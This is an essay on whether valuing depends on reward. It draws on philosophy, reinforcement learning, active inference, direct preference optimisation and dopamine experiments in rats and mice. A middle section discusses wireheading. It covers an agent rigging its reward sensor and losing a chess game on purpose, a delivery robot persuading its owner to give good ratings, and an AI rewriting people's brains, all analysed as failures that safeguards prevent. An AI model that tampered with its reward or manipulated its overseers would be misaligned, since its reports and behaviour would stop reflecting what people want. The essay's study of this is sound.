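People often say they thought they wanted something, tried it and were disappointed. They seem to be correcting a belief about their own values. Wentworth and Lorell take such remarks literally and propose that reward signals are the evidence for our beliefs about what we value.

In their example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. She then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. When she hears that they are very healthy, she thinks better of them, although she has received no new reward. Finally, she realizes that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, whether or not she had good reason to avoid it, so she partly discounts the feeling. We reason similarly when we treat a wet lawn as weaker evidence of rain after learning that someone left the sprinkler on. If reward only trained her, the disgust would just make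 her less likely to eat the dish again, but because she treats it as evidence, she can ask what caused it.

If reward is evidence about a person's values, those values must be real in some sense. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that they are real to the extent that we can summarise her reward signals as the product of one consistent set of values. Readers can discover things about Harry Potter and be wrong about him, even though he doesn't exist, because the books describe him consistently. A woman who expected to enjoy power may likewise find that she hates trampling on people to get it. If she would always have hated it, she has learned something about her values. But if having a child changes what she finds rewarding for years afterwards, her values themselves have changed. If a drug gives her a rush, she can put it down to interference, as we would if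 half a television screen turned blue during a film.

Byrnes objects that some drug users describe the rush as wonderful, not as interference. He suspects that people call a signal faulty when they already dislike the idea of themselves pursuing what causes it, so the judgment follows from their motives and can't be used to check them. Another commenter imagines a child whose friends admire hard work and who comes to find dutiful work satisfying. With different parents, the same child might have come to enjoy solving puzzles. She can discover what she values by attending to her rewards, but those values are contingent, because her upbringing determined what became rewarding.

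### Two jobs for reward

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view by asking what in a person corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. He thinks it would have to be simple enough for the brain to produce from birth and learn from, and it would also have to be what the person is ultimately trying to achieve.

Signals from food, sex and injury could be the reward that teaches. But if they were also the aim, science and love would only be ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that set them off. Another proposal, as in Juechems and Summerfield's account of the student, is that reward is achieving one's goals. Proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish is a credible aim, but people have to acquire such goals, presumably by learning, and de Font-Reaulx argues that this learning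 would itself need an aim. He adds that a wish to prove a theorem is far too sophisticated to work like a signal from sugar.

He concludes that reward signals teach the mind, but what the mind tries to obtain is a separate quantity he calls basic value. Reward signals provide evidence about that quantity. He compares this with sight, where we use light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

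His view also explains how thinking can change what we want. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading how many calories it contains. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the same means-end reasoning as Yudkowsky's penicillin example. Someone can value a flu vaccine because it prevents flu, even if being vaccinated has never felt rewarding.

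### An update with numbers

Formally, de Font-Reaulx assumes a hidden parameter, here called *h*, that fixes the basic value of everything the agent might do. The agent never observes *h*. It observes signals *o*, whose probabilities depend on *h*, and revises its beliefs *b* by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(h) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\, b(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(o \mid h')\, b(h')}$$

It then chooses the action with the highest expected basic value, averaging over the possible values of *h*. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal and the basic value are the same number.

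The hidden parameter could be the delivery robot's *w*. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an injury is as bad as 1,000 late parcels and a 75 per cent chance that it is as bad as 100. The expected *w* is 325, below the threshold of about 389, so the robot takes the fast route. On the way it brushes against a pedestrian, and its owner rates the trip. The robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a bad rating if *w* is 1,000 and a 30 per cent chance if *w* is 100.

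| | Before the rating | After a bad rating | After a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that *w* is 1,000 | 25% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Expected *w* | 325 | 550 | 141 |
| Score of the fast route | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Score of the slow route | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

A bad rating therefore makes the robot switch to the slow route. It expects a bad rating with probability 0.45. If it waits for the rating before choosing its next route, its expected score for that trip is 0.45 × 0.545 + 0.55 × 0.809, or about 0.69, compared with 0.63 without the rating.

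Now suppose the robot could rig its receiver to show a good rating every time. An agent whose goal was good ratings would do it. This robot knows that a rigged receiver would show a good rating whatever *w* is, so it would learn nothing from the display. Its belief would stay at 25 per cent and its expected score at 0.63, so it would gain nothing by rigging the receiver and would lose useful information.

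The robot also has no reason to resist changes in its estimate of *w*. The earlier robot, whose *w* was fixed at 10,000, would resist any attempt to lower it, while this one is trying to serve whatever *w* turns out to be. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the difference with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. The drone has a reason to find out only if it judges its plans by the goal it will have after learning where the customer is.

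### When an agent would still tamper

AI researchers call tampering with one's own reward signal "wireheading". Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that treating reward as evidence doesn't automatically prevent it.

Everitt and Hutter imagine a chess-playing agent that isn't sure what its judge wants. It assigns a probability of two thirds to losing being worth −1, and one third to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. The agent can also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses with a rigged sensor and takes the report at face value, it will become certain that losing is worth 1. This is more than the 0 it expects from a neutral position, so it loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that takes its reward reports at face value in this way values every action exactly as an ordinary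 reward-maximiser does.

The agent's mistake is to trust a sensor that it plans to rig. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting its actions. It may take an action only if, for each possible reward, the probability it assigns to observing that reward equals the probability it assigns to the outcome having that value. If it lost with a rigged sensor, it would be certain to observe a 1, but it believes there is only a one-third chance that losing is worth 1, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an unrigged sensor would have an expected value of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose.

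The restriction works because it stops an agent from planning to change its own beliefs in a convenient direction. For example, looking in the fridge can reveal that there is milk, but deciding to look can't make milk more likely. Everitt and Hutter tested the restriction in a toy model with 20 possible states. The ordinary agent always chose a state with a rigged sensor and the maximum reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with unrigged sensors.

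To avoid wireheading, then, an agent needs either an accurate understanding of where its signals come from or a rule that makes up for the lack of one. This limits de Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational agent of his kind wouldn't wirehead. He shows that an agent could also learn basic value by plain temporal-difference learning if its signals are right on average. But such a learner has no model of what causes its signals, so it would learn from a faked signal as readily as from a real one.

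A system can also tamper with the people it learns from. The post about the sandwich drone raises the question of whether an AI that learns its goals from people would press a magic button that rewrote their brains. Similarly, the delivery robot could try to talk its owner into giving good ratings for dangerous trips. If it considered those ratings as informative as the old ones, it would have the same reason to cheat as the chess player.

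### What the signals are evidence of

Even an agent that never tampers with its reward signal will misjudge value if the signal is systematically misleading. De Font-Reaulx describes a creature for which basic value lies in healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. If a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and its sweetness produces an average signal of 0.8, temporal-difference learning will settle on an estimate of 0.8, and eating more doughnuts won't correct it. Reasoning can help only if the creature already suspects that sweetness is a poor guide to value.

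The delivery robot is in the same position. It learned from a bad rating because it assumed that bad ratings are more likely when *w* is high. If it had assumed the reverse, with a bad rating having a probability of 0.3 when *w* is 1,000 and 0.9 when *w* is 100, the same rating would have cut the chance of the higher value to 10 per cent. The expected *w* would have fallen to 190, and the robot would have kept to the fast route. The robot cannot learn from the ratings alone which assumption is right, because it needs one before it can interpret them.

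Everitt and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). For any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1, there could be another in which each true reward *x* is 1 − *x* but a fault in the signal makes the observed rewards identical. An agent can't distinguish these worlds, so it acts the same way in both. If its true reward averages 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other, and no policy can average more than 0.5 in both. Agents therefore need some assumption about how their signals relate to what matters, and that assumption is a starting point in the Humean sense.

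Everitt and Hutter accept that someone must supply the initial beliefs about value. They suggest inferring these beliefs from a few situations in which the designers know that the sensor is accurate. In their toy model, two well-chosen situations were enough to determine the probabilities of ten possible utility functions, though they leave open how to do this in general. This is a practical answer for engineers, but the agent then starts from its designers' judgment about when to trust the sensor.

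Wentworth and Lorell can reply that a person's values just are the best summary of her signals, so there is no further fact for the signals to get wrong. But then no signal could mislead her consistently. If sugar delights someone at every meal of her life, the best summary will count sugar among her values. A drug rush counts as interference only because it fits badly with her other signals. And as Ngo's examples showed, several simple summaries may fit the same values but imply different choices about what to do next.

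De Font-Reaulx says that his view doesn't commit him to realism about value. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity raises motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who lives for holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy. Whether anything makes those estimates accurate is a further question, which a psychologist can reasonably set aside. But the sugar example depends on that question, since sweetness can mislead a creature only if something makes healthy eating, and not sugar, the right target. Evolution might supply the answer, because sweetness presumably helped our ancestors find nourishing food. But the salmon that dies after spawning is a reason to doubt that evolution's targets are always the right ones for the animal.

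The comparison with sight is least convincing here. Someone who misjudges the distance to a tree can walk there and count her steps. But to check whether sweetness has misled her about food, she has to use other signals, such as how she feels ten years later, and she must already consider those better evidence of what matters.

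## The view that valuing needs no reward at all

Turner's tidying robot and de Font-Reaulx's doughnut-eating creature both receive a reward signal, even if neither is pursuing it. Some systems pursue goals without receiving one. If any of these systems values anything, the training claim and the identity claim are false, at least as claims about every possible agent.

### Planning to make a condition true

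AI researchers have built planners of this kind since about 1970. A classical planner starts with a list of current facts, a list of actions, and a goal. Each action comes with the facts it requires and the facts it changes. The goal is a condition, such as "the parcel is at number 12". The planner computes what would be true after each possible action, then after each pair of actions, and so on, checking each result against the condition. When it finds that loading the parcel, driving to number 12 and unloading would meet the condition, the robot carries out those steps.

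If a road closes, the robot's planner will search for another way round, so the robot isn't following a fixed list of instructions. It never receives a score, and it applies its test to imagined futures before it acts. It could even carry out a plan whose last step destroys it, although no reward could arrive in time to teach it anything.

A sceptic who says that a condition stored in a file is too little to count as valuing has to explain what is missing. Learning from reward is an odd candidate, because if the robot learned from points given for accurate estimates of driving times, it would plan better but wouldn't care any more about the parcel.

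The test doesn't provide priorities, because a future either passes or fails. If the condition is a punctual delivery with no risk of injury, no plan passes and the robot stays in the depot. A programmer could specify which requirement to drop first, giving the other absolute priority, or she could assign penalties to lateness and injury, which would bring back *w*. Someone therefore still has to supply the planner's ranking, even though the planner needs no reward.

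### Expecting what one prefers

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats preferences as expectations. An agent predicts that it will be in the situations it prefers and acts to make the prediction come true. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) tested the idea on a standard problem about a car in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope. Their agent solved the problem, and they say they didn't need "the notion of reward, value or utility".

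In place of a reward function, the agent has a probability distribution *C*, which gives high probability to the states it prefers. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the quantity it minimises, the expected free energy of a course of action *a*, as

$$G(a) = D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid a)\,\|\,C(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

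Here *Q*(*s* | *a*) is the agent's prediction of the states it will reach. The first term, risk, measures how far this prediction is from *C*, using the average of log(*Q*/*C*) weighted by *Q*. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe in those states. It gives a robot a reason to avoid a foggy street, where its camera would reveal little. If the agent can always see which state it is in, only risk matters.

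Suppose the delivery robot can see perfectly, and ignore injuries for now. It arrives on time with probability 0.95 by the fast route and 0.60 by the slow one. If *C* gives a probability of 0.99 to arriving on time, the risk of the fast route is

$$0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.99} + 0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx 0.04$$

and the risk of the slow route is about 1.18, so the robot takes the fast one. But if *C* gives arriving on time a probability of only 0.60, the slow route matches it exactly and has a risk of zero, while the fast route has a risk of 0.33. This robot takes the slow route, even though *C* ranks arriving on time above arriving late and the slow route has no other advantage.

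Da Costa and colleagues worked out when such an agent would still act as a reward-maximiser does. They convert a reward function *R* into preferences by making *C*(*s*) proportional to exp(β*R*(*s*)). A larger β puts more of the probability on the most rewarding states. In the example, the robot switches to the fast route once *C* gives arriving on time a probability above about 0.80. As β grows without limit, the courses of action that minimise expected free energy also maximise expected reward. If several do equally well, the agent picks the one that leaves its future most open, provided it can see its state.

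For decisions with several steps, the match also depends on how the agent plans. Suppose one road leads to a junction where a sign shows which of two bridges is open, and each bridge is equally likely to be the open one. Another road reaches the customer 70 per cent of the time. The standard version of active inference scores sequences of moves fixed in advance. "Junction, then left bridge" works half the time, and so does "junction, then right bridge", so the robot takes the other road. But it could have gone to the junction, read the sign and succeeded every time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard version is guaranteed to maximise reward only when planning one step ahead. A recursive version, which takes into account what the agent will choose after seeing more, maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions affect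 the world and infers the current state exactly.

According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference often does about as well as reinforcement learning on standard tests, though most active inference agents need a learned model of their world and often have to plan explicitly.

### Learning from text and from choices

Language models first learn by imitation. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more likely. Nobody scores what the model writes. If the text comes from careful couriers, the model will tend to write as a careful courier would, because the examples shape its writing as a reward might have.

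Developers then often train the model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. They usually train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to replace both stages with one.

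Their derivation starts from the usual method. It assumes that each reply *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that people choose the better reply more reliably the larger the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big]$$

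where π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it, and β (unrelated to the β above) sets the size of the penalty. Now define a policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With some rearranging, the quantity to maximise becomes

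$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. We can now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\big)$$

*Z*(*x*) would be very expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and the two replies have the same prompt, so the *Z* terms cancel. If *y<sub>w</sub>* is the reply that someone chose and *y<sub>l</sub>* the one they rejected, developers can therefore train the policy directly by minimising the average of

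$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This formula contains no reward model, and the model doesn't have to write anything during training.

Suppose a customer asks whether a delayed parcel will come today, and the model has only two possible replies, an honest no and a soothing yes. Before training, it gives the honest reply with probability 0.2. People choose the honest reply 90 per cent of the time. With β = 1, training raises its probability to about 0.69. The update is larger when a choice goes against the model's current ranking. At that point, each choice of the honest reply raises its probability with a weight of 0.1, and each choice of the soothing reply lowers it with a weight of 0.9. The updates cancel because people choose the honest reply nine times as often.

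The trained model now defines a reward. The honest reply scores log(0.69/0.2), or about 1.24, and the soothing one scores log(0.31/0.8), or about −0.96. The difference is 2.20, which corresponds to a 90 per cent preference in the formula for people's choices. The missing term β log *Z*(*x*) would add the same amount to both scores, so it wouldn't change this difference. But the term can differ between prompts, so the implicit reward ranks replies to the same customer without determining whether honesty to one customer matters more than kindness to another.

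Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this method can represent any reward that the usual method could learn, up to such prompt-only terms. When they trained models to summarise forum posts, the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new method's summaries over human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for reinforcement learning. So the expressibility claim holds for the trained model, although it received no reward signal for anything it did in this stage of training.

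### Stand-ins for reward

One might object that each of these systems contains a reward under another name. The planner has its goal test, the active inference agent has *C*, and the language model has recorded text or people's choices. Some of the mathematics supports this. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, conclude that optimal policies correspond to prior expectations about how the world's hidden states will unfold. *Decision, Inference, and Information* shows that, under certain assumptions, active inference produces the same policy as a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents it as an advantage that engineers don't have to design a separate reward function. But somebody or something still has to determine whether *C* gives punctuality 0.60 or 0.99.

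But *C* isn't always equivalent to a reward for outcomes. The robot whose *C* gives arriving on time a probability of 0.60 prefers a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time to being certain of arriving on time or being certain of arriving late. No rewards for the two outcomes could produce these preferences, because a gamble's expected reward can't be higher than the rewards of both its outcomes. The preferences break the independence axiom, so the theorem of Bowling and colleagues doesn't apply to them. A designer could get the same behaviour by rewarding the robot for the spread of its own predictions, but that reward wouldn't measure how good an outcome is.

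In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive the usual training formula for imitation as a special case of learning an implicit reward. This description led them to try smaller updates during imitation, which raised one model's win rate in a later test from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent. But their derivation assumes that the model is already optimal for some reward when training begins, and we can always find such a reward by choosing one to fit what the model does, just as a stone is optimal for a reward that gives it a point for every second it stays still.

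The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation also depends on what we compare the model with. Someone who has only the trained model, and assumes that it started out giving each reply half the time, will calculate rewards of 0.33 and −0.49, a difference of 0.81 instead of 2.20. We can't tell from the model's present behaviour which calculation is right.

A high implicit reward also doesn't mean that the model will produce the reply. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, from routes that don't. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, yet the model couldn't write a single correct route itself. Training might make a correct route ten times as likely as before, which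 gives it a high implicit reward, but if its probability started at one in a trillion, the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues also compared implicit rewards with separate reward models that started from the same language model and used the same data and training formula. The implicit rewards depended more on the exact wording of replies, so they were less accurate on paraphrased or translated replies. They did as well or better on mathematics and programming questions, which were unlike the training data. So the way two systems compute reward affects what they favour in new cases, even when they learn from the same choices.

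A related dispute in neuroscience concerns value in the technical sense, the total reward an agent can expect. Some researchers doubt that the brain stores such values and suggest that animals learn by policy gradients, which adjust behaviour directly. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these methods still use value for learning, though not for acting. REINFORCE, for example, multiplies each update by the total reward that followed the action, and this total is an estimate of the action's value. They call the estimate "volatile" because the agent uses it once and discards it. The agent can't use the immediate reward instead. The can-collecting robot gets no reward for recharging, so it would never learn to recharge if it learned only from immediate reward. In many laboratory tasks, each choice is rewarded at once and affects nothing later,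 so the immediate reward and the value are the same. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has misled people.

They are right that switching to policy gradients doesn't remove value. But they say value is needed because the agent is assumed to be maximising total reward, and they urge researchers to question that assumption. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a planner that never had that objective.

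All these systems do need some standard for comparing outcomes or actions. A planner whose test accepted every future would have no reason to leave the depot. If people chose between replies by tossing a coin, direct preference optimisation would leave the model as it was. Calling any such standard a reward would make it true that all valuing needs reward, but "reward" would no longer mean anything like a biscuit, a burst of dopamine or a score that arrives after an action. The planner applies its standard before it acts, and the language model learns from choices between replies that already exist.

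### Values in the way we divide up possibilities

An agent can apply a standard only to differences it represents. If the delivery robot's map marks both a child and a dustbin as "obstacle", the robot can't give the child priority, however high *w* is. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that how people divide up possibilities is part of what they value.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different meal. Aronowitz thinks that Masha still values part of her old way of life, although her conscious opinions and feelings are secular.

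The obvious reply is that categories only reflect values. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot built to escape from mazes, because its engineer can derive the most helpful map from the robot's goal, its circumstances and how much computing each map requires. But she denies it for people, whose categories also come from their language, culture and past. In one experiment she cites, French speakers watching a video tended to mark the start of a new event when someone changed direction, while German speakers didn't. Updating all our categories whenever our values changed would also take a great deal of effort.

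This evidence shows that our categories have sources other than our current rewards, but not that the categories contain values. French speakers presumably don't care more about corners. If a friend pointed out Masha's habit and she dropped it without regret, it would be natural to call it a leftover habit. If she felt some loss, her feelings as well as her categories would be evidence of the value.

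Aronowitz's better case is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds. On a theory that places all values in reward, he cares fully about birds and should fix his categories. Aronowitz thinks that if he keeps overlooking such distinctions, he is ambivalent, and could resolve this by changing either his categories or his reward. Part of caring about something does seem to be noticing what affects it. Her view also gives people a reason to revise their values even when their explicit desires don't conflict. A man who picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects birds has some reason to start caring about them, though Aronowitz doesn't think that reason must be decisive. Reward still plays a part in her account, so she is arguing against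 identifying value with reward alone.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals create the categories. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that we group different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose. In their theory, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. Distributions that the agent likes equally form a single "telic state". For someone who only wants to walk to the park, all routes there are equivalent. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass her café and those that don't.

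The agent learns by reducing the distance between the experiences its policy produces and the telic state *S* it wants to reach:

$$\min_{P \in S} D_{KL}\big(P\,\|\,P_\pi\big)$$

Suppose she wants to pass the café on 90 per cent of her walks and now does so on 20 per cent. The distance is about 1.15. If she starts passing it on 60 per cent, the distance falls to 0.23. She can calculate both distances from her goal and a record of her walks, without a separate reward for each step. Amir and colleagues treat maximising total reward as one goal among many that fit this scheme.

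They also discuss where goals come from. If an agent's goals determine what it values, it can't use those values to choose its goals, and if it uses some higher preference instead, we can ask where that came from. They hope to stop this regress by appealing to features that would be useful whatever the goal, such as being able to move between telic states through small changes in policy. A beginner at chess does better aiming to develop her pieces than aiming for a checkmate too far ahead to plan. But this is the same kind of reason Bostrom gives for acquiring resources, since it concerns what helps with almost any goal. When a desired state is too far from the agent's present habits, their procedure adds an easier one in between and keeps the original above it in the ranking. This may teach the walker to start by passing the café on half her walks, but it gives her no new reason to want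 the coffee.

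## What animal and brain experiments show about value and reward

Engineers can build agents that pursue goals without a reward signal, but animals learn from reward. Experiments can help show how much of what animals and people want comes from reward. Many of these experiments measure dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release.

### Dopamine and errors of prediction

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. The main evidence is that these neurons respond at first to an unexpected reward, but once the animal has learned that a cue always comes before the reward, they respond to the cue instead, as *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* reports. Temporal-difference learning predicts this change because the cue is still a surprise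 but the reward no longer is.

Dopamine responses also depend on how much the animal values a reward, not just on its size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes two gambles, one delivering 0.5 or 0.8 ml of liquid and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml, each with even odds. Both deliver 0.65 ml on average, but the animals' choices implied that they valued the second more. When the researchers fed the recorded dopamine responses to a simulated temporal-difference learner, it also learned a higher value for the second.

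Chandra Sripada has built a general theory of the mind, called valuationism, on findings like these. In de Font-Reaulx's summary of the 2025 version, the mind's simple representations of expected value steer behaviour. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, applies the theory to attention and deliberation as well as everyday choices. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) objects that intentions matter too. Someone who has settled on a career doesn't evaluate every other job she hears about. She passes over most of them because they conflict with her plan, including some she would value highly if she considered them.

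The dopamine findings support a modest version of the training claim, that reward teaches animals much of what they pursue. A rat's appetite for salt is evidence against the full claim, that animals acquire values only through reward.

### Wanting what had always been disgusting

A temporal-difference learner stores a number for each cue but not what the cue leads to. Suppose a rat has learned that a lever's appearance means food, and then eats until it is full. A temporal-difference learner would respond to the lever as before until it had met the lever and the unwanted food together. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that when rats had eaten their fill, a food cue quickly produced less dopamine, without further pairings of cue and food. *Reward Bases* discusses a similar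 experiment in which the response was already lower on the first trial. Rats must therefore also remember what a cue leads to, and value it according to their present state.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught 12 rats that whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, water three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

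The researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state they had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They still ignored the third lever. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever.

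Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that adds log κ to the value a rat has learned for a cue, where κ reflects the rat's bodily state. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and a shortage of salt raises κ to 50, the new value is −2 + 3.9 = 1.9, and the rat approaches. But if κ raised the value of every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too, so the rats must have remembered which lever meant salt. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that planning ahead doesn't explain the result by itself either, because the rats' only memories of the taste were of disgust.

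The strict form of the training claim is therefore false of these rats. They had to learn what the lever meant, but they didn't learn to want salt through reward. Evolution probably gave rats a reward function in which salt counts as rewarding whenever the body is short of it. A defender of the claim could cite this, but it would be a concession, because the rats inherited that part of the reward function and didn't learn it.

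Salt is a basic need for which animals have special mechanisms, so the result may not extend to desires such as a wish to become a lawyer. Robinson and Berridge add that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find a metal lever attractive at all. They also contrast their result with work by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and others, in which rats newly short of salt didn't perform an action that would get them salt until they had tasted it while short of it. So a bodily need can immediately change how attractive a cue is, even when it doesn't change what a rat will work for.

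The identity claim does better here. Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity in 21 other rats, divided among four conditions. In several parts of the reward system, activity rose much more in rats that were short of salt and saw the lever than in rats that were only short of salt. The reward system was therefore active as soon as the want appeared. But Schroeder's version of the claim requires the reward system's representations to drive learning, and activity alone doesn't show that they did.

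### Wanting and liking

If the motive claim is right, animals ultimately want reward itself. "Reward" here might mean pleasure or the signal in the brain.

Kent Berridge has long argued that wanting something and liking it are separate processes. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier work and tested what animals could still do after losing dopamine. They concluded that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, but produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about that pleasure. This conflicts with the view that dopamine signals a prediction error, though dopamine could both make rewards attractive and drive learning.

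Researchers judge what rats like from their faces. A rat licks its lips and paws after sugar and gapes after something disgusting. In the salt experiment, most of the rats began to lick as well as to approach, so wanting and liking changed together. But Berridge argues that an animal can want something without getting any pleasure from it, as some addicts seem to. A defender of the motive claim can answer that these addicts wrongly expect pleasure, but not all addicts expect to enjoy the drug.

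The second meaning has better evidence. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) let mice choose freely between two ports and artificially released dopamine in the ventral striatum, a part of the reward system, when the mice chose one particular port. The mice came to favour that port, but they need not have wanted the dopamine. As in Turner's argument about the tidying robot, if dopamine strengthens whatever the animal has just done, mice will return to the port whether or not they want anything that happens inside their brains.

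The rats' nibbling is also hard to explain as a pursuit of reward. The lever wasn't salty, and nibbling it didn't change what they received. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept approaching the sugar lever even if this had reduced their supply of sugar, as animals have in similar experiments. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible would have stopped. This behaviour may be partly reflex, so we can learn little from it about what the rats wanted instead.

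### Learning by repetition

Greenstreet and colleagues focused on a different dopamine signal, in the tail of the striatum. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right for a drink, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward. In the tail, which is further back, it rose when the mouse turned to one side and hardly responded to reward. This response faded as the mouse got used to making that turn after that sound. When the researchers replaced the sound with white noise, the same turn produced a large response again.

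The researchers call this signal an action prediction error because it measures how unexpected the action was, not how well it turned out. When they artificially released dopamine in this region as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice. Releasing dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect.

Suppose that after each low sound, a mouse's expectation of going left moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if it goes left, and a tenth of the way towards 0 if it doesn't. If the mouse chooses at random, its expectation will hover around 0.5, so repetition alone never teaches it the task. But if reward has already taught it to go left four times in five, its expectation will rise towards 0.8 and strengthen the habit.

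A computer model of the mice behaved in this way. It never learned the task with only the repetition signal, but it learned faster with both signals than with reward alone. The real mice fitted this pattern. Eleven mice without a working striatal tail learned more slowly than ten normal ones. In mice with a working striatal tail, switching off neurons there had a consistent effect only once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

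This weakens the training claim less than the salt experiment does, because although the habit depends on repetition, reward determined what the mouse repeated. Quinn's example of the man with the radios also gives us reason to doubt that a habit is a value.

The finding matters more for the identity claim, which needs a reward system that we can distinguish from the rest of the brain. If dopamine in one region carries no information about reward, then "whatever drives learning through dopamine" is too broad a description of that system. Restricting the theory to regions such as the ventral striatum may not solve the problem. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats that learned to predict neutral cues before they learned about rewards. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of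 the ventral striatum, tracked errors in both kinds of prediction. Katz's doubt that the reward system is a single mechanism with a single job looks well founded. The theory might survive if researchers could separate the reward errors from the others. A more direct test would be to look for real cases like that of the father who loses his capacity for reward learning.

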